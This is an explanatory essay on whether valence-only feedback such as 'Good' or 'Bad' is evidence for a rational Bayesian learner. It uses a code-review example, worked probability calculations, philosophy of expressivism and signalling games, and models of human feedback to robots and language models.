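# Whether praise and blame can ever be free of information for a rational learner

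## Praise, blame and the rational learner

Feedback is a response to work a learner has done, such as a teacher's marks on an essay, a senior programmer's comments on a junior's program, or a user's rating of a chatbot's answer. Researchers in education, psychology and machine learning often separate the information about the work from the approval or disapproval that comes with it. Praise and blame might change what a learner does because they are pleasant or unpleasant to receive, or because she infers something from them. They would be free of information if someone could vary how pleasant they are without changing what she infers. Whether that is possible is a question about evidence and probability as much as about psychology.

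Suppose, as a running example, that a learner writes a function to add up the numbers in a list and sends it to a reviewer. The function runs, but its loop stops before the last number, so the total is wrong unless that number is zero. The reviewer might answer "the loop stops one step early", which identifies the fault and more or less gives the fix, or might write only "Bad". If the function had worked, the whole review might have been "Good".

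Valence is how positive or negative a piece of feedback is, apart from any detail it gives. "Nice work, though the loop stops one step early" and "sloppy, the loop stops one step early" identify the same fault with opposite valence. In valence-only feedback, the evaluator approves or disapproves without saying explicitly what was right, what was wrong or what to change. "Good" and "Bad" are the simplest examples.

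The literature draws similar but not identical distinctions. In *Let Me Teach You*, Borges, Tandon and colleagues (2023) applied ideas from educational research to language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots). They list ten dimensions along which feedback can vary, and they separate valence from granularity, the degree of detail. They also review Kulhavy and Stock's 1989 division of feedback into verification, which only classifies the answer as right or wrong, and elaboration, which is everything else. But Borges and colleagues define positive feedback as signalling achievement and negative feedback as signalling a need for improvement. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Electrophysiological Response to the Informative Value of Feedback*, similarly treat valence and informative value as separate components, but then describe valence as the component that indicates wrong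 or correct behaviour. Both definitions make valence informative about the work, whereas the narrower sense, positivity or negativity alone, leaves open whether it is informative.

### Why experimenters want approval on its own

Suppose learners who hear "Good" go on to work longer than learners who hear "Bad". An experimenter can conclude that approval itself motivates learners only if the two groups learned nothing different from the two words. The experimenter therefore wants a pure-valence condition, meant to vary approval and disapproval while giving the learner no information.

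Neuroscientists have also tried to separate the feeling a reward produces from the information it carries. Smith, Rigney and Delgado (2016), in *Distinct Reward Properties are Encoded via Corticostriatal Interactions*, point out that any reward both changes how a person feels and guides what she does next, by indicating that her action was correct. Studies of either property find increased activity in the striatum, a deep brain region central to reward processing, so the activity alone does not show which property produced it. Smith and colleagues built two guessing games to emphasise one property each, but they concede that the game designed for feeling still carried some information.

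*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) pooled 435 studies of feedback and student learning. It measured effects by *d*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. Rewards and punishments had an average effect of 0.24, corrective feedback (right or wrong, plus the correct answer) 0.46, and feedback rich in information 0.99. Comparisons between these figures are rough, because the averages come from different studies with different students and tasks, and the one for rewards and punishments rests on only 39 effects. The paper also describes rewards and punishments inconsistently. It first says that they provide a minimum of information about the task, but its discussion calls them "uninformative". If they do provide a minimum of information, some or all of the 0.24 could come from it.

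A study of feedback for language models has a related gap, because it did not include a second attempt without feedback. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Base, and collected the training questions that it still failed on all four attempts, about 29% of the set. They then gave the model feedback on its failed solutions and asked it to revise them. It corrected its solutions to 7.05% of those questions when told only that the solution was incorrect, 6.88% when also given the correct final answer, and 55.37% when given step-by-step critiques. Detail plainly matters here, but the bare verdict's contribution is harder to judge, since some of the 7% may be what another try would have achieved anyway.

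The objection to pure-valence conditions is that praise can itself carry information. If a reviewer writes "Good" more often about working code than about broken code, the word alone is evidence that the code works. A condition made of such words therefore varies both information and approval, so a change in behaviour under it does not show that approval caused the change.

### Probability and evidence

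To state the objection exactly, one needs some vocabulary from probability theory.

A prior probability is how likely the learner thinks something is before the feedback arrives, such as a 60% chance that her function works. The posterior probability is how likely she thinks it is afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior from the prior, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes this update in two steps. The learner sets the probability of every possibility that the new evidence excludes to zero, then scales up the remaining probabilities by a common factor until they sum to 1 again.

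Counting makes this concrete. Imagine 100 submissions like hers, of which 60 work and 40 do not. The reviewer writes "Good" about 90% of the working ones (54) and, being a little careless, about 30% of the broken ones (12). Everything else gets "Bad". On hearing "Good", the learner crosses out the 34 submissions that would have drawn "Bad". Of the 66 left, 54 work, so her posterior is 54/66, or about 82%. In symbols:

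P(works | "Good") = P("Good" | works) × P(works) / P("Good") = 0.9 × 0.6 / 0.66 ≈ 0.82

If she had heard "Bad", 34 submissions would have remained, 6 of which work, and her probability would have fallen from 60% to about 18%. She can work this out without knowing anything about where the fault is. She needs only an evaluator model, which is a set of assumptions about how likely the reviewer is to praise, blame or stay silent in each possible situation.

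The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of the feedback if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For "Good" and the hypothesis that the function works, it is 0.9/0.3 = 3. For "Bad" it is 0.1/0.7, or one seventh. Skillful Reasoning's *Measuring the Strength of Evidence* calls this number the Bayes factor and explains that the learner should multiply her odds, the ratio of her two probabilities, by it. Her odds that the function works were 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. "Good" multiplies them by 3, to 4.5 to 1, which is the same 82%. Feedback with a likelihood ratio of 1 would leave her odds unchanged.

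The same reasoning applies to medical tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* explains that the probability of disease after a positive result depends on how often the test is positive in sick people, how often it is positive in healthy people, and how common the disease is. A reviewer who is too ready to write "Good" is like a test with many false positives, so her praise is weaker evidence, though still evidence, that the work is good.

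Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Unlike a likelihood ratio, which describes one word on one occasion, it averages over everything the reviewer might have written. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. In the example, the learner begins with 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether her function works, and the review removes 0.29 bits on average. If the reviewer tossed a coin and wrote "Good" for heads, the review would be independent of the quality of the code, and the mutual information would be zero.

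The measure also helps compare bare verdicts with detailed ones. A reviewer who can say only "Good" or "Bad" conveys at most one bit per review, while a comment that reliably picks one fault out of sixteen equally likely ones conveys four bits. So one should expect detailed comments to teach more than bare verdicts, even if bare verdicts convey some information.

### What "rational" means

Calling a learner rational here means only that it holds coherent probabilities and revises them by Bayes' rule after feedback. *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates incoherence with someone who is 75% sure of a claim and 30% sure of its negation. If she is willing to bet at those rates, she will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she spends $105, gets back $100, and loses $5 whether or not the claim is true.

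A coherent learner can still be poorly informed. If she is convinced that this reviewer writes "Good" only as a joke about terrible code, reading it should make her less confident in her function, and that update is coherent. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also want priors free of bias.

The definition also does not imply that people or language models are rational. A standard complaint, described in the same entry, is that the Bayesian norms require infinitely precise probabilities that fit together perfectly, and certainty about every logical truth. No human being could meet those requirements. The last one, taken literally, would also undermine the code-review case, because whether a loop adds up a list is a matter of logic, and a logically omniscient programmer who understood the assignment would not need a reviewer to tell her. The learner in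 the case is ideal only in how she handles the uncertainty she has, which is enough to work out what a piece of feedback supports. Only experiments can show how closely a person or a language model follows the calculation.

### Reward and policy

Much work on feedback, especially in machine learning, uses terms that need not involve probabilities of hypotheses. A reward is a number, such as +1 for "Good" or −1 for "Bad", whose total the learner tries to maximize. A policy is a rule that determines what the learner does in each situation, such as "when looping over a list, stop at the second-last item". Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for adjusting a policy through trial and error to collect more reward. After enough −1s, for example, the learner rarely writes loops that stop early.

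In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) put these ideas in a form that covers dogs and children as well as machines. They represent feedback as a number between −1 and 1, with praise for a dog at perhaps +0.5 and an electric shock at −1. Their reward-maximising learner values an action by the reward it brings now plus the rewards it makes available later, with later ones counting for less. For a language model, the policy is the model's set of probabilities for producing different pieces of text, and the reward can be as simple as the one Zhang and colleagues used, which was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

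The word "Good" can be described either as information about what is correct or as a reward. Ho and colleagues give the example of a two-year-old whose parents hand him candy for using the toilet. He might conclude that using the toilet is correct, or that it is a good way to get candy.

### Content, belief and behaviour

People who argue about "uninformative" feedback tend to conflate whether the feedback has explicit content, whether it changes the learner's beliefs, and whether it changes her behaviour. Nearly every combination of answers to these questions is possible.

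A researcher can judge the explicit content of a message by reading it. When educational researchers call praise uninformative, they mostly mean that it has little explicit content. Hattie and Timperley (2007), in *The Power of Feedback*, observe that remarks such as "Good girl" or "Great effort" usually contain little information about the task, and they cite a meta-analysis in which teachers' praise had an effect size of only 0.12 on achievement. Their description of the words is surely right, but it leaves open what a pupil may infer from hearing them.

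How much a message changes a learner's beliefs depends on the learner as well as the message. In the example, "Bad" took the learner from 60% to 18% even though it has no explicit content. "The loop stops one step early" is much more explicit, but she learns nothing new about the code from it if she spotted the fault a minute after submitting. Borges and colleagues account for this by listing the novelty of the information as a separate dimension from granularity.

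*Well Done! Effects of Positive Feedback on Perceived Self-Efficacy, Flow and Performance*, a 2020 article, cites studies which suggest that people perform better after hearing that they did better than others, even when the claim is untrue. A participant who believes the claim has changed her mind about her own ability, and this mistaken belief may be what raises her performance. The studies therefore don't show that praise works without information.

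Believing a verdict may not change a learner's behaviour, because the learner may have no use for it. Özyurt, Rietze and Thiel (2012) created this situation with a word-learning task in *Prefrontal Neural Activity When Feedback Is Not Relevant to Adjust Performance*. One group of 17 volunteers learned after each trial whether they had done well, but every trial brought new words, so they could not use the verdict to adjust their next answer. A second group of 17 received feedback that carried no information about their performance. Feedback can also change behaviour for the worse. About a third of the effects in Kluger and DeNisi's large 1996 meta-analysis were negative (32% according to Hattie and Timperley, 38% according to Borges and colleagues). The code-review case shows one way this might happen. The learner reads "Bad", rightly concludes that something is broken, and rewrites a line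 that was fine.

Praise or blame would vindicate a pure-valence condition if it changed a learner's behaviour without changing her beliefs. Suppose a reviewer writes "Good" under everything, and the learner knows this. The word leaves her estimate of the function at 60%, but she may still enjoy reading it and stay at the keyboard another hour because of it.

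## The argument that praise and blame are always evidence

Few learners can be sure that a reviewer writes "Good" under everything. More often, a learner suspects that the reviewer approves code submissions without opening them, but cannot rule out that the verdict depends partly on the code.

Suppose she thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the reviewer is responsive. A responsive reviewer writes "Good" about 90% of working functions and 10% of broken ones, while an unresponsive reviewer writes it half the time regardless. She considers her own function as likely to work as not, so her prior is 0.5. The probability of praise in each case is:

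P("Good" | works) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

P("Good" | broken) = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.42

The likelihood ratio is 0.58/0.42, or about 1.38. Because her odds were even, hearing "Good" raises her probability from 0.5 to 0.58, and hearing "Bad" would have lowered it to 0.42. On average, the review removes about 0.019 bits of her initial one bit of uncertainty. The amount is small, but she gains it even though she thinks the reviewer probably pays no attention to the code.

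If the learner thinks the reviewer is responsive with probability r, her posterior after praise is 0.9r + 0.5(1 − r), or 0.5 + 0.4r. The shift of 0.4r shrinks as she grows more cynical, but it is zero only if r is zero. The information she gets from the praise shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to the square of r.

| Probability that the reviewer is responsive | Probability that the code works, after "Good" | Average information about the code |
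|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 bits |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.019 bits |
| 0.02 | 0.508 | 0.00018 bits |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 bits |

### The premises

The calculation is one instance of a general argument with four premises:

1. What the evaluator says depends on the work, or on what the evaluator wants.
2. The learner gives some probability to that dependence.
3. The learner is not already certain about the things on which the feedback depends.
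4. The learner updates by Bayes' rule.

It seems to follow that feedback changes the learner's beliefs. The premises cover what the reviewer wants because a reviewer may care about something other than correctness, such as short code, and praise can then reveal that preference.

Whether a verdict changes a learner's belief depends on her model of the evaluator, not on what the evaluator actually does. The premise that evaluators' verdicts depend on something is easy to accept, since evaluators are usually there to judge the work, but it doesn't establish that the learner will update. If the reviewer secretly tosses a coin, a learner who gives responsiveness a probability of 0.2 still moves to 0.58. If the reviewer reads every line, a learner who is certain that the verdict is a coin toss stays at 0.5, even though someone who had kept a record of past verdicts could have learned a good deal.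 The evaluator's real habits determine whether any change in belief tends towards the truth.

Bonard (2023), in *Natural meaning, probabilistic meaning, and the interpretation of emotional signs*, compares two definitions of information. On Nicholas Shea's definition, a sign carries information about a condition if the objective chance of the condition is higher when the sign occurs than when it doesn't, for some common natural reason within a given region of space and time. Requiring a common reason excludes coincidences. On Andrea Scarantino's definition, a sign carries information about a state, relative to a Bayesian observer's background data, if adding the sign to that data changes the state's probability. Praise decided by a coin toss carries no information about the code in Shea's sense, but it does in Scarantino's, relative to the background data of a learner who thinks the reviewer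 might be responding to the code. An experimenter who hands out praise at random therefore removes the information only in Shea's sense, unless she also tells the participants that the praise is random and they believe her.

The argument assumes an open-minded learner, one who gives the dependence a probability above zero. Coherence alone doesn't require this. Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities, so a possibility that starts at zero stays there. Someone who began certain that the reviewer was tossing a coin would remain certain after a thousand verdicts that all matched the test results. Many philosophers regard this as a defect in a prior, and some require rational priors to give every genuine possibility a probability above zero, a condition they call regularity. But a learner can violate regularity without exposing herself to the sure losses that coherence rules out. The argument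 therefore covers only open-minded learners, though a subjective Bayesian would count some others as rational too.

The argument still holds when the learner is nearly certain. If she was already 99% sure that her function worked, the same praise would raise her confidence to about 99.3%, and her opinion of the code would stop moving only at a probability of exactly 0 or 1. But a learner can also be uncertain about the code and learn nothing. Suppose the reviewer writes "Good" whenever the automated tests pass, and the learner has already watched them pass. The tests miss some faults, so she is not sure that the function works, and she knows exactly how the verdict depends on the code. But all she could have learned from the verdict is the test result, which she already has. This is why the premise has to be about the things the feedback depends on, and why Scarantino's definition refers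 to background data.

The requirement to update by Bayes' rule matters most when the evidence is weak. A learner who follows the rule but rounds every probability to the nearest tenth would move from 0.5 to 0.6 in the original case. But if she gave responsiveness a probability of 0.02, the correct posterior would be 0.508, which she would round back to 0.5. Real people and language models may well do something similar, in which case the argument would hold for the ideal learner but not for them.

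### When opposite dependences cancel

Even an open-minded and uncertain learner may learn nothing about her code from praise, because she may think the reviewer is equally likely to favor working code or broken code. Suppose she thinks the reviewer is equally likely to be honest or contrarian, and her prior that the function works is again 0.5. An honest reviewer praises 90% of working code and 10% of broken code. A contrarian, perhaps someone who writes "Good" sarcastically, praises 10% of working code and 90% of broken code.

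The probability of praise is now 0.5 whether or not the function works, so "Good" leaves her estimate of the code where it was. It is also 0.5 whether the reviewer is honest or contrarian, so she learns nothing about the reviewer either. But her probabilities for the four combinations change a great deal:

| Combination | Before the review | After "Good" |
|---|---|---|
| Working code, honest reviewer | 25% | 45% |
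| Working code, contrarian reviewer | 25% | 5% |
| Broken code, honest reviewer | 25% | 5% |
| Broken code, contrarian reviewer | 25% | 45% |

She has learned how the quality of the code and the character of the reviewer are probably related. Before the review, she gave a probability of 50% that either the code worked and the reviewer was honest, or the code was broken and the reviewer was a contrarian. Now she gives it 90%. The review has removed 0.53 bits of uncertainty about this combination. If she had known the reviewer was honest, the review would have removed the same amount of uncertainty about the code.

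If she runs the tests and finds that the function works, she can conclude that the reviewer is 90% likely to be honest. Without the earlier "Good", she would have learned nothing about the reviewer from the test result. The next time this reviewer praises a function she has no opinion about, her probability that it works should rise from 0.5 to 0.82.

The cancellation is also fragile, because both estimates stay unchanged only when both priors are exactly one half. If she thought the reviewer 55% likely to be honest, praise would raise her probability that the code works from 50% to 54%. If she kept the two types equally likely but started out 60% confident in her function, praise would not change that confidence, but it would raise her probability that the reviewer is honest to 58%.

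One can state the conclusion so that cancellation doesn't threaten it. List every combination of facts about the work and the evaluator to which the learner gives a probability above zero, and call a typical combination w. For a piece of feedback F, Bayes' rule implies

P(w | F) / P(w) = P(F | w) / P(F)

The denominator on the right, P(F), is the average of P(F | w) over all the combinations, weighted by their prior probabilities. If P(F | w) is not the same for every combination, it is above this average for at least one and below it for at least one other, so the learner raises her probability for the first and lowers it for the second. These changes can cancel out only when she adds combinations together, for instance to get the overall probability that the code works.

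This version is secure, but it shows only that the learner changes her mind about some combination of facts. Most people who worry about information in praise have a particular belief in mind, such as the learner's belief that she solved the problem or that she is good at programming. To show that praise affects that belief, one has to show that the praise's likelihood ratio for that hypothesis differs from 1, which depends on the details of the case.

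### Praise as an expression of attitude

One can also object that "Good" can't be informative. When a football supporter shouts "Hurrah!", it would be silly to reply that this is false. Perhaps a reviewer who writes "Good" is likewise venting approval without making a claim.

In ethics this idea is called expressivism. A. J. Ayer wrote an influential early statement of it, and Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard later defended versions of it. Jackson and Pettit (1998), in *A problem for expressivism*, describe it as the view that ethical sentences are neither true nor false, and that they express attitudes for or against something without reporting that the speaker has those attitudes. A verdict on a summing function is hardly an ethical judgement, but the account applies to it fairly easily.

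Jackson and Pettit argue that the two claims don't fit together. They start from a remark of Locke's about voluntary signs. It is arbitrary which words people use for which things, so a community has to settle this by agreement, usually implicitly. People can agree on a word only if they know what it is for. Nobody could sensibly agree to call a shape "Fred" if the person proposing the name refused to show them the shape. So if "good" is a conventional sign of approval, speakers must be able to recognise approval in themselves, and they use the word sincerely only when they believe they approve. But then "That is good" seems to be true when the speaker approves and false when she doesn't. As Jackson and Pettit put it in *Reply to Ridge* (1999), ethical sentences would express beliefs about attitudes. Expressivism would have become subjectivism, the view that ethical sentences report the speaker's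 attitudes.

An expressivist might answer that speakers often express a state without reporting it. "Snow is white" expresses the speaker's belief and reports nothing about her psychology. Jackson and Pettit accept this, but point out that the sentence still reports the content of the belief, that snow is white. If "X is right" worked the same way, it would report the content of the speaker's favourable attitude, which is roughly that X happens, and no expressivist wants to say that "X is right" means that X happens.

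Jackson and Pettit do grant that "Boo" and "Hurrah" are neither true nor false because, they say, the conventions linking these exclamations to people's feelings are too loose. They compare the exclamations to the word "but", which suggests a contrast that doesn't have to exist for the sentence to be true. They argue that ethical terms are too precise to work this way, because people use them in so much careful discussion. It is much less clear that a bare "Good" at the bottom of a code review is equally precise, so by their own standard it might belong with "Hurrah".

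Smith and Stoljar (2003), in *Is There a Lockean Argument Against Expressivism?*, reply by distinguishing agreements about when to use a word from agreements about what the word stands for. An expressivist can accept that people agreed to use "good" when they approve of something, but deny that they agreed to make it stand for their approval, or for anything else that would make claims using it true or false. Smith and Stoljar support this with conditionals. On one well-known account, a speaker learns to say "If it rains, the match will be cancelled" when she thinks cancellation is likely given rain, but it doesn't follow that the sentence has truth conditions.

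Jackson and Pettit (2003), in *Locke, expressivism, conditionals*, answer that some agreements about when to use a sign settle what the sign is for. A witness at a police line-up who agrees to nod when she is in front of the person she believes attacked her can't then complain that she doesn't know what the nod is for. The important condition, in their view, is that people agree to use the sign when they believe something and think it is the right moment to communicate it. They argue that conditionals are different because a conditional probability is not the probability of any proposition, so a conditional has no obvious belief to report, whereas the obvious candidate for "good" is the belief that one approves.

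The line-up example is persuasive about signs that people set up to convey a belief. An expressivist can still doubt that "good" is such a sign, since someone might learn to say "yum" when she likes her food without first forming a belief about her own likes. The evidential argument holds either way, because if people tend to use "good" when they approve, hearing it makes approval more probable. Smith and Stoljar's reply allows an expressivist to accept this pattern of use. *Location, Location, Location* applies a related distinction to Jackson and Pettit's objection, between facts that are part of a claim's content and facts that are only conditions for using it. A condition of use is enough to give the learner evidence, provided that speakers more or less respect it. Even the loose conventions for "Hurrah" make the word more likely from someone who is pleased than from someone who is not.

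Praise could also report something without giving the learner any evidence. Suppose a program attaches the comment "the loop stops one step early" to submitted functions at random. The comment is a report, true of some functions and false of others, but it is no evidence about the function it is attached to. So Jackson and Pettit's conclusion, even if correct, would not establish that praise is evidence, and praise could be evidence even if they were wrong.

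### Signs without statements

*Meaning* (Grice 1957) helps to keep these matters apart by distinguishing natural from nonnatural meaning. Certain spots naturally mean measles, so one can't add "but he hasn't got measles". Three rings on a bus bell nonnaturally mean that the bus is full, and one can add that the conductor has made a mistake. Nonnatural meaning depends on intention. Roughly, a person means something by an utterance if she intends it to produce an effect in an audience by getting the audience to recognise that intention.

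Grice illustrates the role of intention with a jealous husband, Mr X. A photograph of his wife in a compromising situation will make Mr X suspicious whether someone shows it to him or he finds it by accident. A drawing of the same scene will make him suspicious only if he thinks the artist meant to inform him. A written "Good" resembles the drawing, since the learner has to assume that the reviewer wrote it as a verdict. Overhearing the reviewer groan over her code is more like seeing the photograph.

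Another of Grice's examples involves negative feedback. An examiner may fail a candidate to distress him, and may even want him to recognise that purpose. Grice is still not inclined to say that the examiner meant anything, in the nonnatural sense, by failing him. Yet the candidate ordinarily learns a lot about his answers from the result. So feedback can be strong evidence without being a statement or even, on Grice's account, having nonnatural meaning.

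But natural meaning is too strict for most praise. If reviewers sometimes write "Good" about broken code, then "Good" doesn't naturally mean that the code works, any more than spots would mean measles if healthy people often had them. Bonard raises the same difficulty for facial expressions. People fake them, and a face can fall into the pattern of one emotion while the person feels another. Bonard's example is a photograph of the tennis player Serena Williams just after she had won an important point, with what psychologists would classify as an angry face. The only visible cues Bonard finds reliable enough are physical changes such as sweating and dilated pupils, in a suitable context. These indicate that someone is emotionally aroused, but not whether the emotion is positive or negative. For everything else, an observer, like the learner in the code-review case, has to rely on probabilistic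 meaning, which requires only that the sign change the probability of the state.

Probabilistic meaning also shows how much information about the code can be lost by the time the reviewer writes a word of praise. Suppose the reviewer approves of 90% of working functions and 10% of broken ones, and writes "Good" about 90% of the functions that win approval and, out of politeness, about half of the rest. A working function then draws "Good" 86% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) and a broken one 54% of the time. A learner who starts at 0.5 and reads "Good" should be about 61% confident that her function works. If she could observe the reviewer's approval directly, she should be 90% confident. An expressivist can accept all of these figures, because they describe when reviewers use the word and leave open what, if anything, it reports.

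### Praise as a command

A reviewer who writes "Bad" may care more about getting the learner to rewrite the code than about describing it. For similar reasons, some expressivists model ethical language on commands. Jackson and Pettit argue against them that commands have truth conditions. Every competent speaker knows that saying "Shut the door" in the right circumstances commands it, so the sentence has the same function as "I command that the door be shut", which is true if the speaker does command it. They admit that it sounds odd to call an order true. Even if the argument works, this kind of truth is of little use to the learner, who can already see that the reviewer wants a rewrite and would like to know what that implies about the code.

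Philosophers have studied this question with signalling games, which David Lewis introduced in 1969. In the simplest version, a sender observes which of two states holds and sends one of two messages. A receiver, who can't see the state, reads the message and chooses one of two acts. Each act is right for one state, and both players get a payoff of 1 if the receiver chooses correctly and 0 otherwise. In a code review, for example, the reviewer might see whether a function works or is broken, and the learner might keep it or rewrite it. When they coordinate perfectly, the reviewer sends "Bad" only about broken functions, and the learner rewrites only after "Bad".

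It is hard to say whether "Bad" then means "this is broken" or "rewrite this". Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary explanations of indicatives and imperatives*, holds that a signal in such a system refers to a state and an act together, and that the simple game has too little structure to separate description from command. The difference doesn't matter to the learner, because she can infer the state of the code on either reading. The game also has stable outcomes in which the sender always sends the same message and the receiver always does the same thing. No information passes between them, as when a reviewer writes "Good" under everything.

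Huttegger develops Lewis's suggestion that commands differ from descriptions in who has to deliberate. The sender of a command works out what needs doing and the receiver does it, whereas the sender of a description passes on what she has seen and the receiver decides what to do. Huttegger applies this to the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The leopard call is like a command because it usually sends the monkeys straight up trees. The snake call is more like a description because the monkeys stand on two legs, look around, and must then decide what to do. A doctor who tells a patient what to do without saying what is wrong is also issuing something like a command. But doctors prescribe different things for different illnesses, so a patient who knows some medicine can often work out the diagnosis from the prescription.

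Kevin Zollman objected in 2011 that messages in Huttegger's model reveal the state and the act equally well, whereas a command should specify the act and leave the state open. *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen 2025) explains the game Zollman proposed instead, which has one sender and two receivers who need to take different actions. Suppose two programmers have to fix two different files, and the state of the project determines who should take which. The sender could describe the state to both and let each work out which file to take. Or the sender could tell one programmer "take file A" and the other "take file B", and swap the messages when the state changes.

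When the messages are swapped, a programmer who knows which of the two she is, and knows the sender's strategy, can deduce the state with certainty from the message. The case looks like a counterexample to the claim that commands are evidence because "Take file A" settles what its recipient should do, yet the message on its own leaves the state at 50–50 if the two states are equally likely, since the sender sends it in both states, to one programmer or the other. This resembles the case of the honest and contrarian reviewers, where "Good" was uninformative about the code until the learner found out which type of reviewer she had.

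Chen's own game connects commands to states more directly. One part of each message tracks a feature of the world, and the other marks whether the receiver can act immediately or must first consider something only she can see. A command and the corresponding description can then differ only in the marker, so both are equally good evidence of that feature. In Chen's simulations, players who reached an optimal way of communicating arrived at one with this structure about a third of the time.

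Commands may also reveal what the speaker thinks of the person receiving them. *Directives, expressives, and motivation* (2017) presents an economic model of messages between a supervisor and an agent. In one class of equilibria, every directive has negative expressive content, roughly a lack of trust in the agent's competence. The paper suggests this might explain why orders can sound offensive even when they contain more information about the decision. Such an order makes no claim about the agent's ability, so an agent who resents it is responding to something she has inferred.

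### How much information the argument guarantees

If a learner has open-minded priors, then, feedback that might depend on something she doesn't yet know will change at least one of her beliefs about the work or the evaluator. But the amount of information she receives can be arbitrarily small. In the original example, any learner who thinks the reviewer is 4% likely to be responsive receives less than a thousandth of a bit about the code.

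It is therefore usually false that praise gives open-minded learners no information. It may well give them too little to matter, though, and the argument cannot rule that out. To find out, a researcher would need to estimate what her participants assume about the person praising them.

She would also need to know what the participants are deciding, because a small change in belief can produce a large change in behaviour. Suppose the learner adds her function to the shared program only if she is at least 55% confident that it works. At 50% she holds it back. "Good" raises her confidence to 58%, so she adds it, and a review that carries 0.019 bits on average has reversed her decision. With a threshold of 70%, she would have held it back after either verdict. So even when praise carries very little information and changes behaviour a lot, the information may fully explain the change.

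## What praise and blame are evidence about

Blame can tell a learner more about the reviewer than about her code. Take the reviewer whom the learner considers responsive with probability 0.2, and suppose she is now 90% sure that her function works, having tried it on a list that happened to end in zero. The reviewer writes "Bad". The probability of that verdict in each case is:

P("Bad" | works) = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.42

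P("Bad" | broken) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

The overall probability of "Bad" is 0.9 × 0.42 + 0.1 × 0.58, or 0.436, so her confidence in the function falls only from 0.90 to 0.378/0.436, or about 0.87. Her trust in the reviewer falls much further. A responsive reviewer would write "Bad" about this function with probability only 0.18 (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), because the code is probably fine, while an unresponsive one would write it with probability 0.5. Her probability that the reviewer is responsive therefore drops from 0.20 to 0.2 × 0.18/0.436, or about 0.08.

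| Combination | Before the review | Probability of "Bad" | After "Bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working code, responsive reviewer | 18% | 0.1 | 4% |
| Working code, unresponsive reviewer | 72% | 0.5 | 83% |
| Broken code, responsive reviewer | 2% | 0.9 | 4% |
| Broken code, unresponsive reviewer | 8% | 0.5 | 9% |

If the learner instead had no opinion about her code, starting from 0.5, she would think less of it after "Bad", but her trust in the reviewer would stay at 0.20. Praise would have raised the confident learner's confidence in her code slightly, to 0.93, and her trust in the reviewer considerably, to 0.29. She comes to trust reviewers who agree with her, which is reasonable as long as her confidence in the code is justified.

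### Explaining away

Before the review, the learner had no reason to connect the quality of her code with the reviewer's attentiveness. The verdict connects them, because either broken code or an inattentive reviewer could explain it. If a colleague tells her that the reviewer never opened the file, her confidence in the code goes back up to 0.90. If the colleague says that the reviewer read every line, it falls to 0.50. Statisticians use the term "explaining away" for cases like this, where evidence for one possible cause of an observation weakens the case for another.

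A fuller evaluator model includes what the evaluator wants and what type of evaluator she is, which covers her attention, her standards and her kindness. For a piece of feedback F, Bayes' rule gives

P(work, wants, type | F) ∝ P(F | work, wants, type) × P(work, wants, type)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". To find out what the feedback implies about the code alone, the learner adds up the results over every combination of wants and type.

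The learner is also uncertain about her own ability. Her ability affects how likely her work is to be good, so blame from an attentive reviewer should lower her opinion of her ability as well as her opinion of the function. A reviewer who knows her may judge the work against what she usually produces, in which case P(F | work, wants, type) also depends on her ability.

Using any of this requires specifying P(F | work, wants, type). Researchers who build robots and other learning programs have had to do so, and their models differ in what praise depends on.

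### Praise as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a person's response to a robot as a choice from a set of options. The person wants some courses of behaviour more than others, and a reward function represents those wants by giving each course of behaviour a number. The robot doesn't know the function and tries to infer it, assuming that

P(choice | reward) ∝ exp(β × reward of the choice)

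Here exp is the exponential function, and β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is zero, the person chooses at random and the robot learns nothing. As β grows, the person comes closer to always picking the best option, and each choice comes closer to ruling out every reward function under which another option would have been better.

Praise isn't itself a course of behaviour, so Jeon and colleagues have to say which behaviour it stands for. They let praise stand for what the robot did and punishment for what the person expected it to do. This gives

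P(praise | reward) = exp(β × r(done)) / [exp(β × r(done)) + exp(β × r(expected))]

where r is the reward function. They chose this reading because, in earlier experiments, people rewarded and punished robots according to how well they did relative to expectations.

Under this formula, praise is evidence about what the reviewer wants. Suppose she expected a long, clear function and the learner submitted a short, cryptic one that also works. If she wants short code, the submission is worth 2 more than she expected, and if she wants clear code, it is worth 2 less. With β at 1, the probability of praise is 0.88 in the first case and 0.12 in the second, so "Good" multiplies the odds that she wants short code by about 7.4. If her verdicts depend only weakly on what she wants, with β at 0.1, it multiplies those odds by 1.2.

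The set of options the person chose from matters as much as β. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a person who tells a robot not to go into the water. A robot that stands still has obeyed, but if the person had wanted it to stand still, she would probably have said so. Similarly, when someone switches a robot off, the robot can consider that she could have corrected it instead. When a reviewer who often gives explanations writes only "Bad", the learner can ask why. The fault may be obvious, or there may be too many to list. But the learner has to guess what the reviewer considered writing, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse.

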